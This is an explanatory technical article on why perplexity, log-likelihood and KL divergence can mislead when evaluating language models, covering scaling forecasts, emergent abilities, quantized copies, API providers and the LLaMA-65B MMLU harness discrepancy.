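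Even when the important token is obvious, a model can give the correct sentence a lower perplexity without most of the difference coming from that token. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) compared pairs such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". They placed both sentences in a prompt that labeled one as correct, then swapped the labels and measured how the perplexity changed. In four open-weight models, the words that decide the grammar accounted for at most half of the change on the two grammar tasks. Some of the rest came from the full stops. Some spillover is expected, because an odd word changes a Transformer's predictions for everything after it.

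### Accuracy and confidence

Averaging over tokens can't explain a failure on a test with only one token per answer. Veličković and colleagues construct one using yes-or-no questions. Their imaginary model always gives its chosen answer a probability of 1 − γ, its confidence, and the other answer a probability of γ. If it is right on a fraction $a$ of the questions, its log-perplexity is

$$L = -a\ln(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\ln\gamma$$

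A model with 70% accuracy and γ = 0.30 has L = 0.61. A model with 75% accuracy and γ = 0.05 has L = 0.79, so anyone choosing by perplexity would pick the less accurate model. The more confident model has a loss of 3.00 on each wrong answer, compared with 1.20 for the other model. Its advantage on right answers is much smaller, with a loss of 0.05 compared with 0.36.

Setting the two log-perplexities equal gives the accuracy that a more confident model needs in order to match the original. If the new model has γ′ in place of γ, that accuracy is

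$$a' = \frac{L + \ln\gamma'}{\ln\gamma' - \ln(1-\gamma')}$$

With L = 0.61 and γ′ = 0.05, the required accuracy is 81%, so the more confident model would need 11 more percentage points of accuracy to tie on perplexity. As γ′ approaches zero, the required accuracy approaches 100%. By the same formula, a much less accurate model can have lower perplexity if the original model is right much more often than its probabilities suggest, as in the last two rows.

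| Accuracy | γ | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.61 | 1.84 |
| 75% | 0.05 | 0.79 | 2.20 |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.55 | 1.74 |
| 77% | 0.20 | 0.54 | 1.72 |

Whether the choice is a mistake depends on how the model will be used. Someone who uses only the answers would be better off with the 75% model. But that model is wrong five times as often as its probabilities imply, so someone who acts on those probabilities might be better off with the 70% model, whose confidence matches its accuracy.

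An evaluator with access to the logits can correct the ranking in this example. Raising the temperature to about 2.7 lowers the 75% model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.75 without changing any of its answers, and its log-perplexity falls to 0.56, below the 70% model's 0.61. But finding the right temperature requires a set of questions with known answers, and anyone who has those can count how many the model gets right.

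Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer on parity to see how often real checkpoints fall on the wrong side of this trade-off. The model reads a string of bits and predicts 0 if the number of 1s is even and 1 if it is odd. Transformers have trouble applying this rule to strings longer than the ones in training. The researchers trained the model on strings of up to 16 bits for 5,000 steps, saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, and tested each one on new strings of the same lengths and on strings of 128 bits.

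On the familiar lengths, the correlation between log-perplexity and accuracy was −0.94, so perplexity was a good guide to the best checkpoint. On the 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, so checkpoints with worse perplexity tended to be more accurate. The most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities and was among the most confident, which fits the explanation that a few confident mistakes can raise perplexity more than many correct answers lower it.

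All the checkpoints come from training one small model on one artificial task, so we can't infer from the experiment how common the reversal is. It does show that even if perplexity is reliable on familiar material, a developer can't assume it will be reliable on unfamiliar material. Veličković and colleagues accept Fang and colleagues' argument that averaging causes trouble in long texts. But LongPPL would not remove the problem that confidence causes, because it applies the same logarithm to the tokens that remain.

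### People are worse at predicting the next token

If loss measured general ability, people should do well on it compared with early language models. In 2022, Buck, Fabien and Lawrence tested this for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and reported the results in *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*. On a website, sixty people saw the beginning of a random web document and guessed the next token. After each guess, they saw the real token and guessed the one after it.

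The players made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. On the same data, GPT-3 got 49%. A model with only 125 million weights, roughly the size and quality of OpenAI's first GPT, beat every player but one, and that player had guessed only 70 tokens. Practice didn't seem to help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%.

Loss depends on the whole probability distribution, so guessing the top token doesn't fully capture it. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so Buck and colleagues also showed people two tokens and asked how likely each was to be the real one. They estimated from 1,640 such comparisons that people had a higher perplexity than even a two-layer toy model. This estimate is much rougher than the top-token measurement because it treats all the players as sharing one distribution, limits them to 11 possible ratios, and penalizes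 people who are bad at stating probabilities even if they understand the text.

The players could write far more coherent text than the small models that beat them. Buck and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to assign the right probability to all of them. Much of the loss therefore depends on guessing word choice and sentence structure, which matters little for most uses of a model, so a model with a better loss than a person isn't necessarily more capable. Comparing two models is easier, especially if they were trained on similar data, but a difference in loss may still come partly from skills that the evaluator doesn't care about.

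### From log-likelihood to accuracy

One way to avoid irrelevant tokens is to compute the log-likelihood of the correct answer to a test question. This number improves fairly predictably as developers train larger models on more data, but accuracy on the same question often doesn't. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced where the predictability goes in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

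They tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how strongly a model's score correlated with the computation used to train it, at each step of the calculation that turns log-likelihood into accuracy. The figures below are for ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

| Score for one question | Share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
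|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the correct option | About 90% |
| Probability of the correct option | About 90% |
| Correct option's share of the probability on all listed options | About 40% |
| Accuracy: 1 if the correct option has the largest share, otherwise 0 | Lower still |

Turning a log-likelihood into a probability doesn't change the order of the models, so the rank correlations stay the same. They drop sharply when the calculation includes the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It answers correctly if the three wrong options get 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them gets all of the remaining 0.6. The log-likelihood of the correct option is −0.92 in both cases.

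The probabilities of the wrong options often rise along with that of the correct one, because all the options are plausible text and a better model assigns plausible text more probability. Even for a given probability of the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. These fluctuations do not cancel when averaged over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another can change whether the model answers a question correctly.

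Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which gives partial credit based on the squared errors in the probabilities. It did not restore the lost correlation, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. An evaluator with access to the logits can follow all of these steps, while one who sees only the chosen answer gets just the last and least predictable number. But log-likelihood is easier to predict partly because it leaves out the comparison with the wrong options, which determines whether the model is right.

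### Do abilities appear suddenly?

All-or-nothing scoring can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gives each correct token probability p, the chance of a correct answer is p⁵.

| Probability of each correct token | Log-likelihood of the answer | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3.47 | 3% |
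| 0.6 | −2.55 | 8% |
| 0.7 | −1.78 | 17% |
| 0.8 | −1.12 | 33% |
| 0.9 | −0.53 | 59% |

Each row improves on the one above by the same 0.1 per token, but someone who looked only at the last column might conclude that the smallest model could not do the task and the largest could. The effect is stronger for longer answers, and at 20 tokens the chance of a fully correct answer rises from about one in a million to 12%.

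This arithmetic is central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) used the term for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, which would make them impossible to forecast by extending a trend. In a 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that these abilities seem to appear suddenly because of the metric researchers choose. They showed that larger models get steadily more of the digits right in addition problems, as Quanta Magazine reported in 2024.

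The choice of metric does not seem to explain every case. The 2022 paper had already checked three tasks using metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also questions the criterion used in the reply to conclude that most metrics show no emergence. Under that criterion, four models of increasing size scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not count as emergence.

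Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found more evidence of real thresholds in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same data and tested them on 12 benchmarks. On eight of these, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models stayed at chance until the loss dropped to about 2.2. Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the correct option on the two sets of exam questions. This probability can change smoothly, but it showed the same threshold.

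A third explanation is that sudden jumps in ability come partly from luck in training. Most studies train only one model of each size, because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the data. They tested the models on adding numbers longer than those in training. At many model sizes, the runs split into one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually as models got larger. A researcher with one run per size would see a sudden jump when the run at the next size happened to land in the successful group.

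Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B after randomly resetting its last layer and training it further with 80 different seeds. When 10% of the new training data consisted of questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, some runs never learned the answer format and scored near 0%, while others scored 25% or more. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B scored around chance or better in all 80 runs. The smaller model's split also appeared in the loss, so the scoring rule did not create it. Resetting one layer is a substitute for training a language model from scratch that takes less compute, and full training runs may vary less.

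Each of the three accounts can be right about different tasks. A smoother metric can show whether the scoring rule produced a jump, and more training runs can show whether chance did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

### Predicting benchmark scores from loss

Developers care about this dispute because they want to forecast how good a large model will be before paying to train it. Under controlled conditions, loss can predict benchmark scores very well. In the study by Du and colleagues, models with equal loss got about the same scores regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. Across the 12 benchmarks, the rank correlation between loss and score ranged from −0.80 to −0.996.

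In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion weights, and tested the models on 12 popular benchmarks. An S-shaped function of the loss, or of a related measure such as the log-probability of the answer, generally accounted for more than 95% of the variation in accuracy.

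Even so, predicting accuracy directly from computation worked better than predicting it through loss. Krajewski and colleagues compared the two methods on models trained with more computation than any of those used for fitting. The direct method used a simple power law and had an average relative error of 2.0%. The two-step method predicted loss from computation and then accuracy from loss, and its better version had an error of 6.4%. It often fitted the smaller models well, but errors in its first step carried over into the second.

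Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) were much more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to reveal a pattern, or showed no trend.

Differences in design explain part of the disagreement. Krajewski and colleagues used one architecture, one training recipe and, for their main results, one data mixture. They fitted the power law only to models that scored at least five percentage points above chance. Lourie and colleagues looked at a wider set of tasks and models trained on several collections of text. They also found that a task could show no visible trend in one study and a clear trend in another, in one case because the first study's models covered too narrow a range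 of losses.

Comparing models by loss also depends on the text used to compute the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, on CoQA, a conversational question-answering test. The RedPajama models scored higher at the same loss on web text, but the C4 models scored higher at the same loss on computer code. Krajewski and colleagues found a related limit in models trained only on C4. Scores on general questions still improved predictably, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance.

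One response is to use the losses on individual tokens instead of their average. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to predict a model's future benchmark scores from these losses and its earlier scores on the same benchmarks. This keeps information that an average discards, much as LongPPL does, but the network learns which tokens matter. Like the curves fitted by Krajewski and colleagues, the method needs benchmark results from existing models before it can forecast scores from losses.

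## Comparing a compressed model with its original

Perplexity can mislead a developer who is choosing between two different checkpoints. When one model is a compressed copy of the other, an evaluator with both sets of weights can compare every logit on any text. This measures exactly how much the copy's logits differ from the original's, but it does not show whether the copy has become worse.

The usual way to compress a model is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits than the 16 commonly used for published weights. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard method, which takes a group of weights, often 128, divides the range from the smallest to the largest into equal steps, and rounds each weight to the nearest level. With $b$ bits there are $2^b$ levels. If the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45, 4 bits give 16 levels that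 are 0.05 apart, so a weight of 0.12 becomes 0.10. Kim (2026), in *NariQ*, used a more elaborate form of rounding to reduce Qwen3.8-27B from 55.6 GB to about 11 GB at 3 bits per weight, which fits on a consumer graphics card.

### Four ways to measure the change

Two common measures compare overall scores: the change in perplexity and the change in benchmark accuracy. Two others compare the models item by item: the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their next-token distributions, and the share of answers that change. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) calls the first pair capability metrics and the second pair distance metrics.

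Perplexity can stay the same when compression changes a model's predictions, because gains on some tokens cancel losses on others. If the original gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.4 each, and the compressed copy gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the product is 0.16 for both models and so the perplexity is the same. When Dutta and colleagues compared Llama 2 13B with quantized copies on Wikipedia text, the differences in log-likelihood were spread roughly evenly on either side of zero.

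KL divergence avoids this cancellation by comparing the whole distributions at each position. If $p$ is the original's distribution and $\hat p$ is the copy's, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat p) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{\hat p(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The result is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Evaluators usually average it over all the positions in a text. Here are two possible copies of a model with a three-token vocabulary:

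| Token | Original | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| "no" | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "maybe" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.022 | 0.024 |

For copy A, the three terms are 0.112, −0.089 and 0. Under greedy decoding, copy A outputs "no" where the original outputs "yes". Copy B still outputs "yes", even though its divergence is slightly larger. If the correct answer is "no", copy A's output corrects the original's error.

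KL figures are also hard to compare across reports. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. Among copies of one model tested on one text, a lower KL almost always meant fewer changes in the most probable token. When copies were paired across different models and texts, the copy with the lower KL had more changes in 10.8% of pairs. Total variation, a simpler measure, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It ranked only 1.3% of these pairs in the wrong order. Both copies in the table have a total variation of 0.10.

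Software can also miscalculate KL divergence. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that the standard function in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, understated the average divergence of two 8-bit copies by 19.0% and 4.4%. For one of them, it returned a negative or infinite value on about 30% of tokens.

### Twelve changed answers and the same accuracy

Suppose the original model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. After quantization, 6 of its right answers turn wrong and 6 of its wrong answers turn right.

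| | Copy right | Copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 64 | 6 |
| Original wrong | 6 | 24 |

Both models score 70%, but on 12 of the 100 questions one is right and the other is wrong. Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft Research call such changes "flips" and found them in nearly every compressed model they tested. They applied six quantization schemes to chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families and ran seven benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, plus tests of mathematics, trivia and conversation. The table shows their MMLU results for one popular quantization library, with accuracy changes in percentage points.

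| Model | Accuracy at 16 bits | Change at 8 bits | Flips at 8 bits | Change at 4 bits | Flips at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.21% | −0.30 | 4.15% | −1.51 | 10.65% |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.54% | −0.10 | 3.35% | −1.31 | 8.09% |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.17% | −0.55 | 3.32% | −0.78 | 5.65% |
| Yi 6B | 62.95% | 0.00 | 3.62% | −2.07 | 10.90% |
| Yi 34B | 74.89% | +0.05 | 2.51% | −1.57 | 7.44% |

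A gentler 8-bit scheme, which left the network's intermediate values at 16 bits, flipped at most 1.4% of MMLU answers. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, Cohere's Command R+ scored 69.522% at both 16 and 8 bits, but 12.4% of its answers flipped. The 8-bit version failed 82 problems that the 16-bit version had solved, and solved 82 that it had failed. Restarting a model or changing how many questions it processes at once can also flip answers, and *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work that counts only the flips beyond this background level.

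The gains nearly match the losses, even though a random change to a four-option answer is more likely to select a wrong option than the right one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin between the probabilities of the two most probable options. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B had an average margin of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so its wrong answers were easier to change. At 4 bits, 5.0% of its right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones. Their figures imply that about half of the changed wrong answers became correct, more than the third expected by chance, presumably because the correct option was often the model's second choice.

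It is less clear whether users would notice the flips. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. Llama 2 70B's score fell from 7.43 out of ten to 7.06 at 8 bits and 7.02 at 4 bits, but the 13B model's score rose from 6.52 to 6.81 at 4 bits. They attribute such gains to noise in the grading, and noise of that size could also explain much of the 70B model's drop. They also read the 70B model's answers themselves and found the compressed versions clearly worse, though they describe this judgment as subjective.

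### Why a divergence can't show harm

The formula for KL divergence contains the two models' probabilities and nothing about which answer is correct. A copy that fixes the original's mistakes therefore gets a worse figure than one that repeats them. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, make the missing information explicit. If $V$ of $N$ answers flip, and a fraction $f$ of those flips are improvements, then

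$$\text{copy's score} = \text{original's score} + \frac{V(2f-1)}{N}$$

In the example, $V$ is 12 and $f$ is one half, so the score does not change. Nine improvements and three losses would raise it by six points, and the reverse would lower it by six. KL divergence helps to predict $V$, but $f$ depends on the answer key.

Nikolić and colleagues compared KL divergence with benchmark scores for 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B. The benchmarks covered coding, mathematics, tool use and following instructions. Across all versions, a higher KL was associated with a lower average score, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the versions closest to the original, the ones most users would choose between, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24. In these groups, KL still correlated with the number of flips, at 0.94 and 0.55.

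The researchers set the boundary of the "closest" group where the correlation stopped being significant, so the lack of a significant correlation within it is partly a product of that choice. But when they instead used every version that kept at least 99% of the original's score, the correlations were still only −0.07 and −0.23. Both groups are small, with 16 to 22 versions of each model and little variation in score, so a weak relationship could still exist. Some of the researchers work for ByteShape, a company that publishes quantized models.

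Almeida Felicio gives a starker example with two methods that compress a model by setting some of its weights to zero. On GSM8K, both moved Gemma 3 4B by 0.10 nats and changed nearly the same share of tokens, but one lowered its accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8 points.

Divergence is still useful for rejecting badly damaged copies, and a very low value suggests that a copy has kept its accuracy. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) added increasing amounts of noise to six models and found that they all kept their accuracy while the divergence stayed below 0.01. Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should behave like the original, even where the original is wrong. Someone who needs a drop-in replacement may therefore want to measure how much the two models differ, whether or not the differences affect accuracy.

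### Do small divergences build up over long answers?

Evaluators usually measure KL by running both models on the same fixed text, so a different prediction at one position doesn't change the text that follows. When a model writes its own answer, one changed token can alter everything after it. If the copy has a 1% chance of picking a different token at each step, the chance of at least one difference is 63% after 100 tokens and almost 100% after 1,000. At that rate, long answers will nearly always differ in wording, but a solution that says "so" instead of "therefore" can still reach the same result.

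This matters most for reasoning models, which write out thousands of tokens of working before they answer. Liu and colleagues tested such models on mathematics, science and programming, and found little sign that errors build up under mild quantization. With 4-bit weights, the average score of a 32-billion-weight model fell from 74.5% to 73.7%, and its answers did not get longer. On 120 competition problems, where its answers ran to over 10,000 tokens, it scored 61.67% both before and after quantization. With another method of rounding to 4 bits, however, it solved ten fewer of those problems.

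At 3 bits, the same model's average fell to 71.3%, and a 1.5-billion-weight model's fell from 48.7% to 32.1%. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) examined the small model's failures on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Quantizing the model to 3 bits cut its accuracy from 85.6% to 47.0% and made its answers 4.5 times longer. In 139 of its 265 failures at 3 bits, it reached the correct answer and then abandoned it, compared with 19 of 72 failures at 16 bits.

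The logits helped explain why. The two versions differed most where the original was already uncertain and least on mathematical symbols. The tokens with the highest divergence included "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which often start a new line of reasoning. Lotfi and colleagues then lowered the logits of 50 such hesitation words. Across five models, this shortened answers by 12% to 23% on average, usually without reducing accuracy. In the 3-bit model, it removed up to 58% of the failures in which the model abandoned a correct answer.

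Small errors can build up even more in agents, which work through a task by calling software tools many times. Kim cites published results for a 3-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B that scored 96.9% on competition mathematics, against 97.7% for the original, but solved only 63% as many tasks on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark that takes about 150 tool calls per task. Kim's own 3-bit copy, adjusted using text that the original wrote during agent sessions, solved 47 of 113 tasks, against 44 for the original, so length alone doesn't explain the other copy's loss. Each model had one attempt per task, and the three-task lead could easily be due to chance.

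Compression can also damage an agent while barely changing its final score. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated customer-service tasks. On the telecom tasks, Gemma-4-31B scored 66.7% at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per task, so the agent usually had time to recover. Counting only successes with at most two failed calls widened the gap from 1.3 points to 16.7. Most of the other models showed no significant increase in errors, and the 4-bit Gemma mostly repeated mistakes it had already made at 16 bits.

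### The same weights from different providers

Large open models need expensive hardware, so many evaluators pay a provider to run them and receive only text. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that smaller or quantized variants cost less to serve, which gives providers a reason to quantize. But many differences between providers have more ordinary causes.

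Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks independently, tested several open models through different providers. It used GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and averaged four runs. Every model's score depended on the provider. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits, returned empty or cut-off answers, or allowed shorter answers than they advertised. An intermediary service failed to pass one provider the correct setting for how much a model should reason, so all three reasoning levels performed the same. Newer models fared worse than established ones.

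Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times, then counted it as a wrong answer. A model that is right 80% of the time would therefore score 72% if its provider failed to answer a tenth of the questions. The gaps reflect unreliable service as well as changes to the model. Epoch AI normally clears such errors before publishing scores.

Epoch AI concludes from this experience that bugs and instability at providers are the largest source of evaluation errors. The evaluator's own choices also affect scores. One model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, though that spread could be due to chance. On a benchmark of programming tasks, changing the software that runs the agent changed scores by up to 15%. Evaluators can control and report these choices, but they may not know that a provider has cut an answer short.

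Having a model's weights helps an evaluator check whether a provider is really serving that model. *API-TAIL* (2026) computes how probable the provider's answers are under a local copy of the model and checks whether too many are unusual. The test has to tolerate differences in hardware and settings among honest providers. It raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 honest services. When a different model secretly wrote 10% of the answers, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of the 16 settings tested. Epoch AI says methods for detecting quantization also require knowing the provider's software and controlling its random seed, which not every provider offers.

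## One multiple-choice test, three scores: LLaMA-65B on MMLU

A provider can change a model's score by serving it badly, but evaluators can also get very different scores when they run the same weights on their own machines. This happened in 2023 with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. The cause was the harness, the software that gives a model the questions and scores its answers. Each question has four options and one correct answer, so a harness doesn't have to recognize correct answers in unfamiliar wording, but it still needs a rule for deciding which option the model has chosen.

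Users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, noticed that LLaMA-65B scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. LLaMA-65B is a base model from Meta with 65 billion weights. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the difference to the code. Meta had adapted the scoring code of the exam's creators at UC Berkeley, while the leaderboard used a harness from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research lab. Hugging Face ran eight models through both and through a third harness, Stanford's HELM. Guessing on MMLU would score about 0.25.

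| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.470 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 0.269 | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

LLaMA-65B scored about 15 percentage points lower under the EleutherAI harness, a difference of some 2,000 questions, and fell behind Falcon-40B. The harness also raised the scores of the three weakest models by 7 to 10 points, so it was not simply stricter. Someone who trained a perfect copy of LLaMA-65B and compared its score under this harness with the one in Meta's paper might have concluded that the training had gone wrong.

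### Three ways to read an answer

All three harnesses show the model five solved examples, followed by the question, the four lettered options and the word "Answer:". They then read the model's choice in different ways:

- The original code compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and takes the highest. It ignores the rest of the vocabulary.
- HELM takes the most probable token in the whole vocabulary and gives credit only if that token is the correct letter.
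- The EleutherAI harness, in its January 2023 version, computes the log-likelihood of each complete option, including both the letter and the text, and takes the highest.

The three methods give different results on this invented question. The correct answer is B, but the most probable next token is a stray word, "Zygote", with a probability of 0.30. After any option letter, the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to each token of that option's text, because it can copy the text from the prompt.

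| Option | Probability of the letter | Tokens in the text | Probability of letter and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 5 | 0.116 |
| B (correct) | 0.25 | 20 | 0.090 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | 0.077 |
| D | 0.05 | 5 | 0.039 |

The original code picks B and marks the model right. HELM gets "Zygote" and marks it wrong. The EleutherAI harness picks A because B's text is longer, and each extra token lowers its total probability.

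The solved examples make the model less likely to answer with anything but one of the four letters, which helps to explain why HELM and the original code nearly agree. With identical prompts, HELM could never give a higher score than the original code, because a letter that is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary is also more probable than the other three letters. HELM scores Falcon-40B 1.3 points higher, so something else must cause that gap, such as small differences in the wording of the prompts. Hugging Face didn't test how much each difference between the harnesses contributed to LLaMA-65B's drop.

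Contributors to the EleutherAI harness resolved the discrepancy by rewriting its MMLU test to match the original code. Hugging Face then announced that it was updating the whole leaderboard with the new version. This made the scores comparable but did not show that the original method was best. Hugging Face considered choosing whichever method gave the highest average score. It said this was the original code, although HELM's average over the eight models is slightly higher, at 0.426 against 0.423. It also worried that restricting answers to the four option letters might help weak models too much.

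All three methods use the same logits. Hugging Face had access to the weights, so it could run each method and find out why the scores differed, but nothing in the weights determines which score is the model's real one.

### Longer answers get lower probabilities

Many harnesses also score base models in the cloze format. The prompt contains the question but not the options, and the harness computes how probable each option's text is as a continuation. This suits a base model's training, but the probability of a text depends on more than whether it is a correct answer.

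One fault of comparing total probabilities is that it penalizes longer answers. A two-token option with a probability of 0.5 per token has a total probability of 0.25. A five-token option with 0.7 per token has a total of 0.17, so the shorter option wins even though the model gives each token of the longer one a higher probability. Dividing each option's log-likelihood by its number of tokens gives −0.69 for the short option and −0.36 for the long one, which reverses the choice.

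The EleutherAI harness can divide by the number of characters instead, so that the result doesn't depend on the tokenizer. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) argues that this advantage is irrelevant when the harness only compares options within one model, and points out that dividing by characters favors "yes" over "no" because "yes" is one letter longer. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 0.50 and "yes" 0.45. Counting the space before each word, the log-likelihood per character is −0.23 for "no" and −0.20 for "yes", so "yes" wins. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, this method raised the accuracy of a small base model, Pythia-1B, from 56.6% to 61.1% without any change to the model.

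Length normalization can help a lot on one benchmark and hurt on another. In *Surface Form Competition* (2021), Holtzman, West and colleagues report that dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, where the model has to choose a sensible continuation of a passage. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, it lowered the same model's accuracy from 73.5% to 67.0%. They suggest that the wrong options in HellaSwag are strange in themselves, while many right answers in ARC Easy are stock phrases that already have a high probability.

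### Synonyms split the probability

The other fault is that different wordings of the same answer split the probability, like "1865" and "in 1865" in the Civil War example. If the options include only "PC", the probability a model gives to "computer" doesn't count toward it. Asked which North American nation has the most people, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada", but it ranks "Canada" higher if the option reads "U.S. of A." instead.

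Holtzman and colleagues proposed to correct for this by measuring how much the question raises the probability of each option:

$$\text{score}(y) = \ln \frac{p(y \mid \text{question})}{p(y \mid \text{neutral prompt})}$$

The neutral prompt is a short phrase such as "the answer is:", and the score is a form of pointwise mutual information (PMI). Suppose the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". If the probability of "whirlpool bath" is 0.00001 after the neutral prompt and 0.001 after the question, while that of "puddle" rises from 0.0005 to 0.002, then "puddle" is still more probable after the question. But "whirlpool bath" has the higher PMI, because its probability rose by a factor of 100, compared with four for "puddle".

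PMI scored highest or tied for highest on 63% to 87% of the datasets, depending on which GPT-2 or GPT-3 model was tested. It raised the largest GPT-3's score from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC Easy.

It is less clear that PMI works by removing competition between synonyms. Holtzman and colleagues tested this by reversing questions about cause and effect. After "The bar closed because", GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-likelihood of about −16 and "it was 3:30 AM" about −20, although both are good explanations. In the reversed version, the model read one of the two times first, and the software scored the same text, "the bar closed", which had a log-likelihood of about −12 after either time.

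This removes the competition, so accuracy by raw probability should have risen clearly if competition had been causing many errors. It rose for four of the eight models, fell for three and stayed the same for one. Holtzman and colleagues still conclude that competition was the main cause. The reversed sentences may be less natural, which could hide part of the benefit.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, showed how to bound the effect of synonyms without listing them. Suppose a model gives "whirlpool bath" 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for every other text. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", "puddle" and its synonyms would total only 0.45, and the model would still choose "whirlpool bath". In general, synonyms can't change the choice when the leftover probability is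 smaller than the gap between the top two options.

Showing the model the options is a simple way to reduce the leftover probability. When the prompt also included two solved examples with their options, synonyms could have affected at most 5% of instruction-tuned models' choices. If synonyms had been a major cause of errors, accuracy should have improved as well. It did for the instruction-tuned FLAN-T5, and on MMLU the rank correlation between accuracy and the probability on the listed options was 1.00. For curie, a smaller GPT-3 base model, the correlation was −0.84, so prompts that put more probability on the options tended to have lower accuracy.

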